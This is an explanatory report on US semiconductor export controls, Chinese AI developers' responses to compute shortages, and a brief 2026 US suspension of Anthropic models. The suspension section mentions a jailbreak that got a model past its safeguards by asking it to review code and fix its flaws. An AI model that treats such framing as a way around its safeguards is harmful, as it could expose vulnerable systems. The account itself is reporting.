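# Frontier AI developers under chip export controls: whether they keep scaling, and what this means for compute governance

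## How the chip controls work and how they have changed since 2022

Chip export controls require a government licence to send advanced semiconductors, or the machines for making them, to certain countries or companies. The United States has applied such controls to AI chips bound for China since October 2022. The stated aim is to keep Chinese organisations from training and running AI models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or espionage. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Those in China, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance, have kept releasing new models despite the controls, usually some months behind their American rivals.

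The controls are also the most ambitious attempt so far at compute governance, which means using chips and data centres, or knowledge about them, to influence who develops AI, how fast and on what terms. Their success depends a good deal on details such as where a customer's parent company has its headquarters or whether two data centres share a network.

### Why chips give governments a lever

Compute means the computing power used to train and run AI models. How much a developer has depends on the number and type of its chips and how long they run. Training a large language model takes a lot of compute because it involves repeatedly adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers while the model processes trillions of words of text.

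The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 that the field still uses for comparison, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would take around 800 years on one H100 and about a month on ten thousand working together. The largest American runs have used well over 10^26 operations.

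The hard part is getting many chips to work together. Chips in a cluster constantly exchange intermediate results, so performance depends on the speed of the links between them and of the memory beside each chip, as well as on how fast each chip does arithmetic. Developers also need chips for experiments before a large training run and for answering users afterward.

Very few companies can supply such chips, so a government that can regulate those companies controls nearly the whole supply. Nvidia designs most of the chips, followed by AMD and the in-house teams at Google and Amazon. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest features.

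Under foreign direct product rules, American export law can also apply to items that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan stays subject to that law even after another company has built it into a server abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. An export licence is its permission for a particular transaction, so a licence requirement is not necessarily a ban. How restrictive the requirement is depends largely on how BIS reviews applications. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review", BIS weighs each sale on its merits.

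To decide which chips need a licence, BIS measures them by total processing performance, or TPP. An article in the National Law Review (2026) gives the calculation:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers

The factor of two is there because a multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. The H100 can do about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so the result is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. On 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, and the result is the same. The formula weights speed by bit length so that a manufacturer can't move a chip across the control threshold just by quoting its speed in a different number format.

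Analysts add up mixed stocks of chips using a related unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the number of H100s that would have the same peak processing speed. Nvidia's newer B200, at roughly 36,000 TPP, counts as about 2.3 H100e. The unit is somewhat crude because it leaves out memory and the links between chips.

### Tightening and loosening, 2022 to 2026

BIS released the original controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022 and published them in the Federal Register on 13 October. They covered advanced computing chips, computers containing those chips, certain chipmaking items, and transactions for supercomputers and semiconductor manufacturing. A chip fell under the controls only if it combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia soon sold China the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing speed of its A100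 and H100 but had slower links.

BIS closed that gap a year later with two further rules, released on 17 October 2023 according to its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024). The Federal Register published the chip rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), on 25 October. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that performance density, a chip's TPP relative to its area, replaced link speed as a criterion. BIS also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries, and required sellers of weaker chips in a "grey zone" to notify it beforehand. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, fell within the new limits. It had about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but somewhat faster memory, which made it poor for training and fairly good for running trained models.

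The December 2024 package aimed to limit China's ability to make such chips itself. BIS announced it on 2 December in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), which said the controls targeted the production of advanced semiconductors for weapons, AI and advanced computing. The main rule, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), was published in the Federal Register on 5 December but took effect on 2 December. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), it controlled HBM for the first time and added two foreign direct product rules; alongside it, BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List, its register of organisations that need a licence for goods others can buy freely. The HBM control matters because a Chinese factory that can make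 processors still needs a supply of memory.

The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last weeks. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was published in the Federal Register on 16 January 2025. It applies to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and to firms that package and test the chips. Both must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise.

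BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, had come out a day earlier and was far more sweeping. It would have required a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, with some exceptions. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), 18 allied countries could buy without a licence, many others faced a cap per country, and applications for the most sensitive destinations were likely to be refused. Any single recipient could still receive roughly 1,700 H100s (26.9 million TPP) a year without a licence. The rule also covered the weights (the trained internal numbers) of the most advanced closed AI models.

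None of this took practical effect, because the Trump administration dropped the plan shortly before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reported that BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule, left the older restrictions on China in place and did not say what would replace the rule. BIS also issued guidance with this decision, warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law. The guidance told exporters to treat a data-centre operator's training of models for Chinese companies as a red flag, which calls for further checks but doesn't forbid the sale, because military or intelligence uses were possible.

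The US government regulated the H20 separately, mostly outside the published rules. In April 2025 it told Nvidia directly that the company now needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July Nvidia said that officials had assured it of licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

A more formal loosening followed on 15 January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for China and Macau but moved some chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 with more and faster memory, so on paper it was a large step up from the H20. Sales also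 depended on Beijing's position on the purchases.

The controls have not moved steadily in one direction. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter control, "albeit in fits and starts". Within eleven months of 2026, BIS made it easier to sell the H200 to China but harder to rent one to a Chinese company in Malaysia.

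### The gap that renting opened

Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network, usually by renting them. The October 2023 rule barred anyone from sending restricted chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not specify whether a data centre in Malaysia that rented its chips to such an entity was importing them for it. BIS had earlier issued general advice that providing computing capacity fell outside export law, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Much of the cloud industry relied on that advice, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes.

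Chinese firms therefore rented computing capacity abroad. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed a good part of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Some of the region's imports were probably smuggled into China, but companies that could rent chips openly had less reason to smuggle them.

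### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced its rule on remote access to advanced chips in a press release dated 15 November (BIS, 2026) and filed the text for public inspection the next day. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, though some news reports said it took effect immediately. The text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI" because a presidential order changed the official terminology. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that the rule came amid a dispute between the Treasury and Commerce departments over Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

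**Who needs a licence.** Under the new control, anyone who exports advanced AI chips or servers, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the goods are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the list of countries under an American arms embargo. The list includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea and about twenty others. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance therefore counts as Chinese. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the computing power of a firm from an unlisted country also counts if the firm trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

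The rule applies to data centres in any country except the United States. Chips inside the United States have not been exported, so the rule does not by its terms cover a Chinese company that rents computing power in Texas. Data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

At 15,832 TPP each, it takes 758 H100s to pass the 12 million TPP threshold, and fewer if the chips are newer. The National Law Review gives approximate figures for several models, which can be converted to H100-equivalents by division.

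| Chip | TPP per chip | H100-equivalents | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 223 |

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 chips, which is the same threshold counted in B200s. Nvidia sells the B200 in racks of 72, so five racks, or 360 chips, would exceed it.

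This threshold is small by the standards of frontier AI. On the assumptions used earlier, 758 H100s would take slightly more than a year to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, and the model would be out of date by then. WilmerHale call the threshold "notably low" and note that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule allowed more than twice as much without a licence. The two limits aren't quite comparable, because the older one capped a year's shipments to one recipient, while the new one caps the access that Chinese and other listed companies have at any time. How much computing power the rule takes away in practice depends on how much these companies were renting.

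An operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's access across several buildings, because BIS adds up the access at "linked data centers". These are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link between them is enough. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The definition doesn't obviously cover a developer that rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies, though such a developer could not easily use them for a single training run.

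It is unclear from the law firms' summaries whether customers at the same site are counted together or separately. WilmerHale describe the total as the access that the listed companies receive at a site, so two Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would together count as almost 16 million TPP. Katten refer to access for "a" company from a restricted country and advise operators to keep a tally for each customer group. On that reading, each customer stays below 8 million TPP, so neither needs a licence.

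**Customer checks.** The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, which under American export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS says a chip seller, such as Nvidia or a server maker, should obtain evidence of the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt.

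The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for local banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and whoever holds the chips by then must get a licence. Suppliers who ship without a licence must tell recipients about this requirement, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Unlike many export rules, this one does not exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content.

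**Existing contracts.** Data centres that were already supplying listed companies above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 (90 days after 19 November) to continue. Those that do not get one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

BIS also maintains that part of this trade has been illegal since 2023. It reads the older words "for an entity" as already requiring a licence where a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it encourages firms that broke this requirement to report themselves. A Chinese tenant using 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre would meet this older test but stay below the new threshold of 12 million TPP, while one using 1,000 of 10,000 H100s would exceed the threshold but not meet the older test.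 Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deals contestable, and lawyers also question whether Congress has given the agency any power over rented computing.

**Recommender systems.** One exemption from the licence requirement covers commercial recommender systems that only rank or suggest products and posts to users. A system that also generates text, images or software does not qualify, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A company like ByteDance, which runs recommendation feeds and trains language models, would have to use separate chips for the two jobs. Katten found another inconsistency here, since the introduction to the rule implies that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days too.

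Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for the chips themselves, whatever they plan to do with them. BIS sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent to these countries will be passed on to forbidden users. It will judge each application partly by how good the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need a licence, provided the exporter files monthly reports. These reports include the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity (National Law Review, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep importing chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it still needs one to rent them to a Chinese developer above the threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports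 a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

The reports could be as useful as the licences, because they give BIS a running record of where a large share of the region's chips are.

**Foundries.** A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent restricted chips might design its own and have a factory outside China make them. The January 2025 rule had left foundries and packaging firms several ways to show that an advanced chip was not restricted, including attestations about the finished product. BIS has now removed two of these where the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in China, in certain other countries of concern or in one of the five newly controlled countries. BIS must generally have approved or authorised such a designer. The change also has side effects outside China. Holland & Knight single out Israeli designers, who cannot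 qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

BIS will review applications to supply computing power above the threshold case by case, with no presumption of approval or denial, so it could grant most of these rental licences or almost none. Direct sales to Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial, except for chips in the H200's class. The rule may also change, because it is an interim final rule, which binds companies from the day it takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing data centres need their licences.

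## Why developers cut off from chips keep building

Chinese developers say openly that the controls hurt them. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese business publication that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The interview appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. At the time DeepSeek was funded by Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, and had no plans to raise outside capital. It admitted to having 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Dylan Patel guessed that it had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips, which include the H100.

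Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to reach the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and the way training proceeds, and another factor of two to how much a model learns from a given amount of data. A company can work on both without buying chips, and Liang didn't conclude that DeepSeek should hold back until it could buy more. DeepSeek had already redesigned attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it, so that it used between 5 and 13 percent of the memory of the usual design.

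He also said that DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. A founder with those aims has little reason to pause development for a few years because his rivals have better hardware.

By 2026 DeepSeek also wanted money. In May it completed its first outside fundraising, of 50 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion), with Liang putting in 40 percent, according to The Low Down. A document that purports to be a transcript of his meeting with the investors leaked in July. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) summarizes it as saying that compute is the one thing keeping China's best labs from catching the American ones. The introduction to Sinocism's translation describes the text as a lightly edited write-up of more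 than three hours of talk, so the exact wording may not be Liang's. He had made the same complaint about compute in public two years earlier.

### Four ways to live with a shortage

A developer that can't buy the chips it wants can wait for the rules to change, rent chips abroad, get more out of the chips it has, or move to domestic ones.

Renting chips abroad disrupts a developer's work the least. Most AI programs use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software layer, and they run the same way on a rented H100 in Malaysia as on one in Beijing. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, describes the Chinese alternatives to CUDA as too immature to replace it fully. But another government can end the renting, as the November 2026 rule may do. Chinese companies are already looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local firms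 with no obvious ties to China, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Industry insiders told the Journal that such arrangements are risky and that clusters large enough to train a new model will be hard to find.

Developers save compute in several ways. Some build sparse models, which use only a small part of their parameters (the trained internal numbers) for each token, a word or piece of a word. Tencent's Hy4 flash uses 12 billion of its 224 billion parameters per token, and Baidu's Ernie 5.5 Flash uses 14 billion of its 280 billion, according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. A developer can also skip training a new base model, the step that uses the most compute. Z.ai kept the same base model for GLM-5.3 and put most of its effort into post-training, which trains an existing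 model further on particular skills. By the company's own figures, this made the model 50 percent better at coding than GLM-5.2.

The move to domestic chips began with inference, or running a finished model to answer users, which usually takes less computing power than training. Two people in the chip industry told the New York Times that DeepSeek optimised its spring 2026 model to run on Huawei chips but still trained it on Nvidia's (*Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*, The Business Times). DeepSeek's technical papers list changes that would make other companies' chips work better with its models. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, read these passages as a plea to Huawei and other chipmakers. People familiar with DeepSeek's plans have since said it is training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips.

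Switching to Huawei's Ascend chips takes a lot of engineering time, even when the chips are available. RAND describes a trade-off between near-term progress on models and resilience to sanctions, because an engineer who spends a month making training software work on Ascend chips does not spend that month on the next model. In mid-2025 RAND counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, practitioners put Huawei's chips roughly two generations behind the leading international ones.

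Most developers use several of these options together. According to ServerNews' *Tencent*, a Russian summary of reporting by The Register, Tencent said in August 2025 that it had enough chips to train models for several years. It still later tried to rent large amounts of capacity abroad, including from the American company Oracle in a deal that fell through in November 2026. Meanwhile, it was moving its inference to domestic chips. Tencent presumably sought more capacity because its plans grew faster than its stock of chips.

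### What "waiting" can mean

Commentators who describe Chinese developers as waiting for controls to ease may have quite different behaviour in mind.

**Suspending a training run.** In the strictest sense, a developer is waiting if it has the money, people and data for a larger run but postpones it because it expects to get better chips. This differs from a run that takes longer because the developer has too few chips. On earnings calls in November 2026, the heads of Tencent and Alibaba spoke of chip shortages and the delays they cause, and they looked to domestic chips for relief rather than to a change in US policy. A company could postpone a run without telling anyone, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing that from an ordinary delay.

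**Keeping Nvidia-based software while renting.** The developer keeps training and releasing models but delays switching to other chips. This was common until recently. According to the Wall Street Journal report, the top Chinese labs continued to build their flagship models on Nvidia hardware, especially in the intensive early stages of training, despite their government's push for domestic chips. Some may have expected easier access to Nvidia's chips later, but those chips were also better, so a developer with no expectations about policy would have made the same choice.

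**Lobbying for access.** In January 2026, senior figures from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now usually called Z.ai) publicly warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up, partly because of American export controls. One China technology analyst suggested that they were trying to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). This is plausible, because Washington was about to ease its rules on that chip and Chinese officials were pressing companies to buy domestic ones. If the analyst is right, the warnings deserve slightly less weight. They probably still reflected a real problem, though, because several of the same companies were visibly short of computing power later in the year.

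In May 2026, New York Times reporters wrote that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were starting to design their systems "around the constraints rather than waiting for them to disappear". That description fits DeepSeek's work on inference but fits its training less well, since the same reporters wrote that DeepSeek had trained the model in question on Nvidia chips.

### When waiting pays: an illustration

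A simple model shows why a developer might refuse to wait even if it thinks export controls will probably ease someday. The numbers are invented, and only the relationships between them matter.

If the restricted chips have the same chance, h, of becoming available each month, the expected wait is 1/h months. At h = 5 percent, that is 20 months. If moving to domestic chips takes 9 months, waiting is quicker on average only when h is above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

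| Monthly chance of easing (h) | Expected wait | Chance of still waiting after 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 months | 83% |
| 5% | 20 months | 63% |
| 11% | about 9 months | 35% |
| 20% | 5 months | 13% |

If h is constant, the time a developer has already waited does not shorten its expected remaining wait. A developer that has waited nine months at 5 percent a month still faces an expected 20 months more. It can end up making the same decision every quarter with the same expected wait ahead.

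Speed is not the only consideration, because both choices cost money. Let c be the cost of each month without a competitive new model, in lost customers and lost investors. Let K be the extra cost of switching, such as rewriting software, retraining engineers and putting up with failed runs on unfamiliar hardware. Waiting then costs c/h on average and switching costs 9c + K, so waiting is cheaper when

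h > 1 / (9 + K/c)

If K equals the loss from three months of missed releases, the threshold falls from 11 percent to 1/12, or about 8 percent. Larger losses from switching give a developer more reason to wait, while larger losses from delay give it more reason to switch sooner.

Renting changes the result considerably. Suppose a developer can rent enough Nvidia chips to keep releasing models, somewhat late, and loses only a quarter as much each month as it would with no chips. Switching costs the same as before, but that now equals 12 months of this smaller loss, so the threshold becomes 1/(9 + 12), or just under 5 percent. A developer that puts h at 5 percent should then stay with Nvidia while it can rent and start switching when it can't. Roughly this happened in 2026, though growing confidence in Chinese chips and pressure from Beijing would also explain it.

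K is also a sunk cost once the developer has paid it. If Washington eases the rules a month after a developer finishes switching, the developer still has working software for domestic chips and no need to abandon it, though it may buy Nvidia chips as a supplement. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, in The Straits Times, reports that Zhang Yi, the founder of the Chinese research firm iiMedia, told AFP the shift will become "irreversible" once domestic hardware and software work together. In the model, easing has its greatest effect on developers that haven't switched yet.

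The weakest assumption is probably that domestic chips will be available after nine months. A developer may finish the software and then find that Huawei has sold its whole output to others. In that case, moving takes longer than planned, and waiting looks better than it does in the model.

Nobody knows h either. Between October 2022 and early December 2026, about 50 months, the United States clearly eased chip sales to China twice, for the H20 in July 2025 and for the H200 in January 2026, which is a rate of 4 percent a month. Leaving out the H20, because it was poor for training, gives 2 percent. But even if the true chance were 10 percent a month, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of seeing two or fewer easings in 50 months, so we can't tell from the record which side of the threshold a developer is on.

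US approval alone does not get chips to a developer either. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee in April 2026 that no H200s had gone to China, where the authorities had told companies to buy domestic chips. In November Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200, according to the Hürriyet Daily News. A developer therefore needs both governments and the supplier to agree at the same time. If the US government had a 10 percent chance of agreeing in a given month and the Chinese government had an independent 50 percent chance, h would be 5 percent.

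The chance also changes over time, rising before a summit between the two presidents and falling after a scandal. The November rule followed a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, which no planner at a Chinese lab could have forecast. The US government can also cut off a chip it had allowed, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. A company that expects to use its chips for several years has to consider whether it will be able to get more of them, as well as spare parts and support for the ones it has.

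### Start-ups need the next model to survive

In the model, c is the cost of a month without a new release, and it is much higher for some developers than for others. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise the money they need to operate, according to an Economist article in the Hindustan Times. Ivan Su of Morningstar, a financial-services firm, told the magazine that for companies without a cash-generating business "stalling out is an existential risk". Investors can be generous as long as developers keep releasing models. Z.ai and MiniMax together raised more than $1 billion when they listed their shares in January 2026, the same week as the warnings about China's slim chances.

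A developer needs computing power to train a model, and again after release to serve its users. The Wall Street Journal reported that Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after it released its flagship, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and that in October it apologised for limiting usage after an update, Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the report is accurate, Moonshot was turning away paying customers just when its product was most attractive, which a company with spare chips would be unlikely to do.

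Over the weekend of 15 November 2026, DeepSeek rationed its free chatbot. It stopped letting users continue conversations inactive for more than about seven days, cut the longest permitted input to roughly 40,000 Chinese characters and introduced a daily quota, according to City News Service's *How China's AI Boyfriends Ran Into DeepSeek's Server Bill*. Many of the angriest users had carried on romances with a character in a single thread for months, and the app's rating in Xiaomi's store fell to 2.6 out of 5. DeepSeek kept separate rules for its paid developer service.

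Accounts of the reason differ. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that DeepSeek was shifting computing power to training. World Journal's *中國算力不足 DeepSeek功能降級* ("China Short of Computing Power, DeepSeek Features Downgraded") attributes the change to a surge in demand. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to many companies' models, weekly use of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 33.6 trillion tokens in late October, more than four times the level of early August. Idle conversations take up scarce memory on the chips, so cutting them off frees capacity for active users. Both explanations could be true, but only the Wall Street Journal's, which rests on unnamed sources, would mean that DeepSeek is putting its next model ahead of its current users.

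The new rule is very unlikely to have caused the rationing by itself. DeepSeek had been having interruptions since October, before BIS announced the rule, and existing data centres have until February 2027 to get a licence.

At large companies, too, serving users competes with research for computing power. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of computing power to next-generation research "whereas we are stretched thin", with most of Alibaba's resources going to meet delivery demands. He put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough in the next three to five years at less than 20 percent. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) relays both remarks from a Bloomberg report.

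### What revenue and stockpiles buy

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would suffer less from releasing a model late than the start-ups would. They earn money from shopping, games and advertising, probably hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, and are first in line for the best Chinese ones. If any Chinese developers could comfortably wait for the rules to ease, these companies could, so what their executives told investors after the November rule is a fairly good test of whether developers will wait.

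Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China", no matter when a company had begun leasing or building abroad. He expected the next version of Tencent's model to take longer. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, was calmer about the cloud business, which mainly runs inference. He said Tencent's more efficient models could now run on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Lau expected all Chinese companies to rely on domestic suppliers in the longer run.

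Tencent's spending is further evidence of this. Its capital expenditure rose from 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter to 81.4 billion in the third, more than in the whole of 2025. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports from the earnings call that the company expects spending to stay around this peak through 2027 and fall gradually from 2028. Tencent also prepaid suppliers for computing power. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* gives free cash flow of minus 69.1 billion yuan with these prepayments and plus 16.9 billion without them, so they came to about 86 billion yuan in the quarter. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in total, so a start-up bidding for the same scarce capacity can't match Tencent's spending.

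On Alibaba's call the next day, chief executive Eddie Wu was gloomier about the near term. He said that 2027 and 2028 might be the tightest two years for computing power in China. Alibaba might lower its capital spending and its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力*. This was the closest any of these executives came to a retreat in November. Yet Wu also said that Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on chips from T-Head, its chip-design subsidiary. He expected that the great majority of models, including those of partners and customers, would eventually be trained entirely on domestic chips. In September, before the new rule, Alibaba had outlined later Qwen models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

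Wu's confidence in T-Head warrants some caution. ITHome's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026) notes that nine days before the call, Alibaba had announced plans to list T-Head separately in Hong Kong, at a value that various institutions put between $20 billion and $62 billion. The planned listing gave Wu a strong reason to praise the chips. Lau had no chip subsidiary to sell and made much the same long-run forecast, which makes it somewhat more credible. But neither executive could easily have told investors, or the Chinese government, that his plan depended on the US loosening its export controls.

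The mood was worse outside the large companies. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the chip rule and the American labs' efforts against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) together were a "total lockdown" in the short term. He said people in the industry were worried but not yet depressed, and more determined to switch to domestic chips. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education company, saw hardly any effect on firms like his, because few companies that build applications train their own models.

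### American developers, and the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic

The export rules don't limit what American developers buy at home. These developers are also short of computing power, but money does more to relieve their shortage. According to World Journal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called compute the company's deepest business problem and said it chose to go public largely to raise cash for compute. Money could not solve Liang's shortage in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals also compete for customers, so each has a strong reason to keep scaling whatever happens to the Chinese labs.

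Export controls can also restrict American developers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

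The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. But it argued that if recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers.

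That is one party's account of evidence that the government had not published. FDD, a Washington institute that favours tighter chip controls, gives a different background in *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). A presidential order of 2 June had asked developers to submit models to a voluntary 30-day test before release, and FDD says Anthropic released Fable without doing so. Anthropic says it worked with the US government and others to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Both claims can be true if that work took place outside the new procedure.

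The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

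For those 18 days Anthropic was waiting for a control to ease. Unlike a Chinese chip buyer, it was negotiating directly with the one government that had to agree, so h in the illustration was high. It could also keep selling its other models in the meantime, which made c bearable.

Chinese developers may also face export controls on their own models. FDD cites a Reuters report of 7 July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss such controls. They would cover both closed and open models, with simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring for the strongest. Later that month, leaders of Chinese labs told the Asia Society's delegation that the government was not pressing them to close their models.

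## The case for closing the remaining channels

Supporters of tighter controls see the shortages at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent as a sign that the existing rules work and would work better with fewer gaps. Many of their figures come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that estimates how much computing power each country would gain under different export policies. Anthropic uses similar figures to argue that the United States could secure a lead of one to two years. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created to monitor how trade with China affects security, has recommended stricter export rules.

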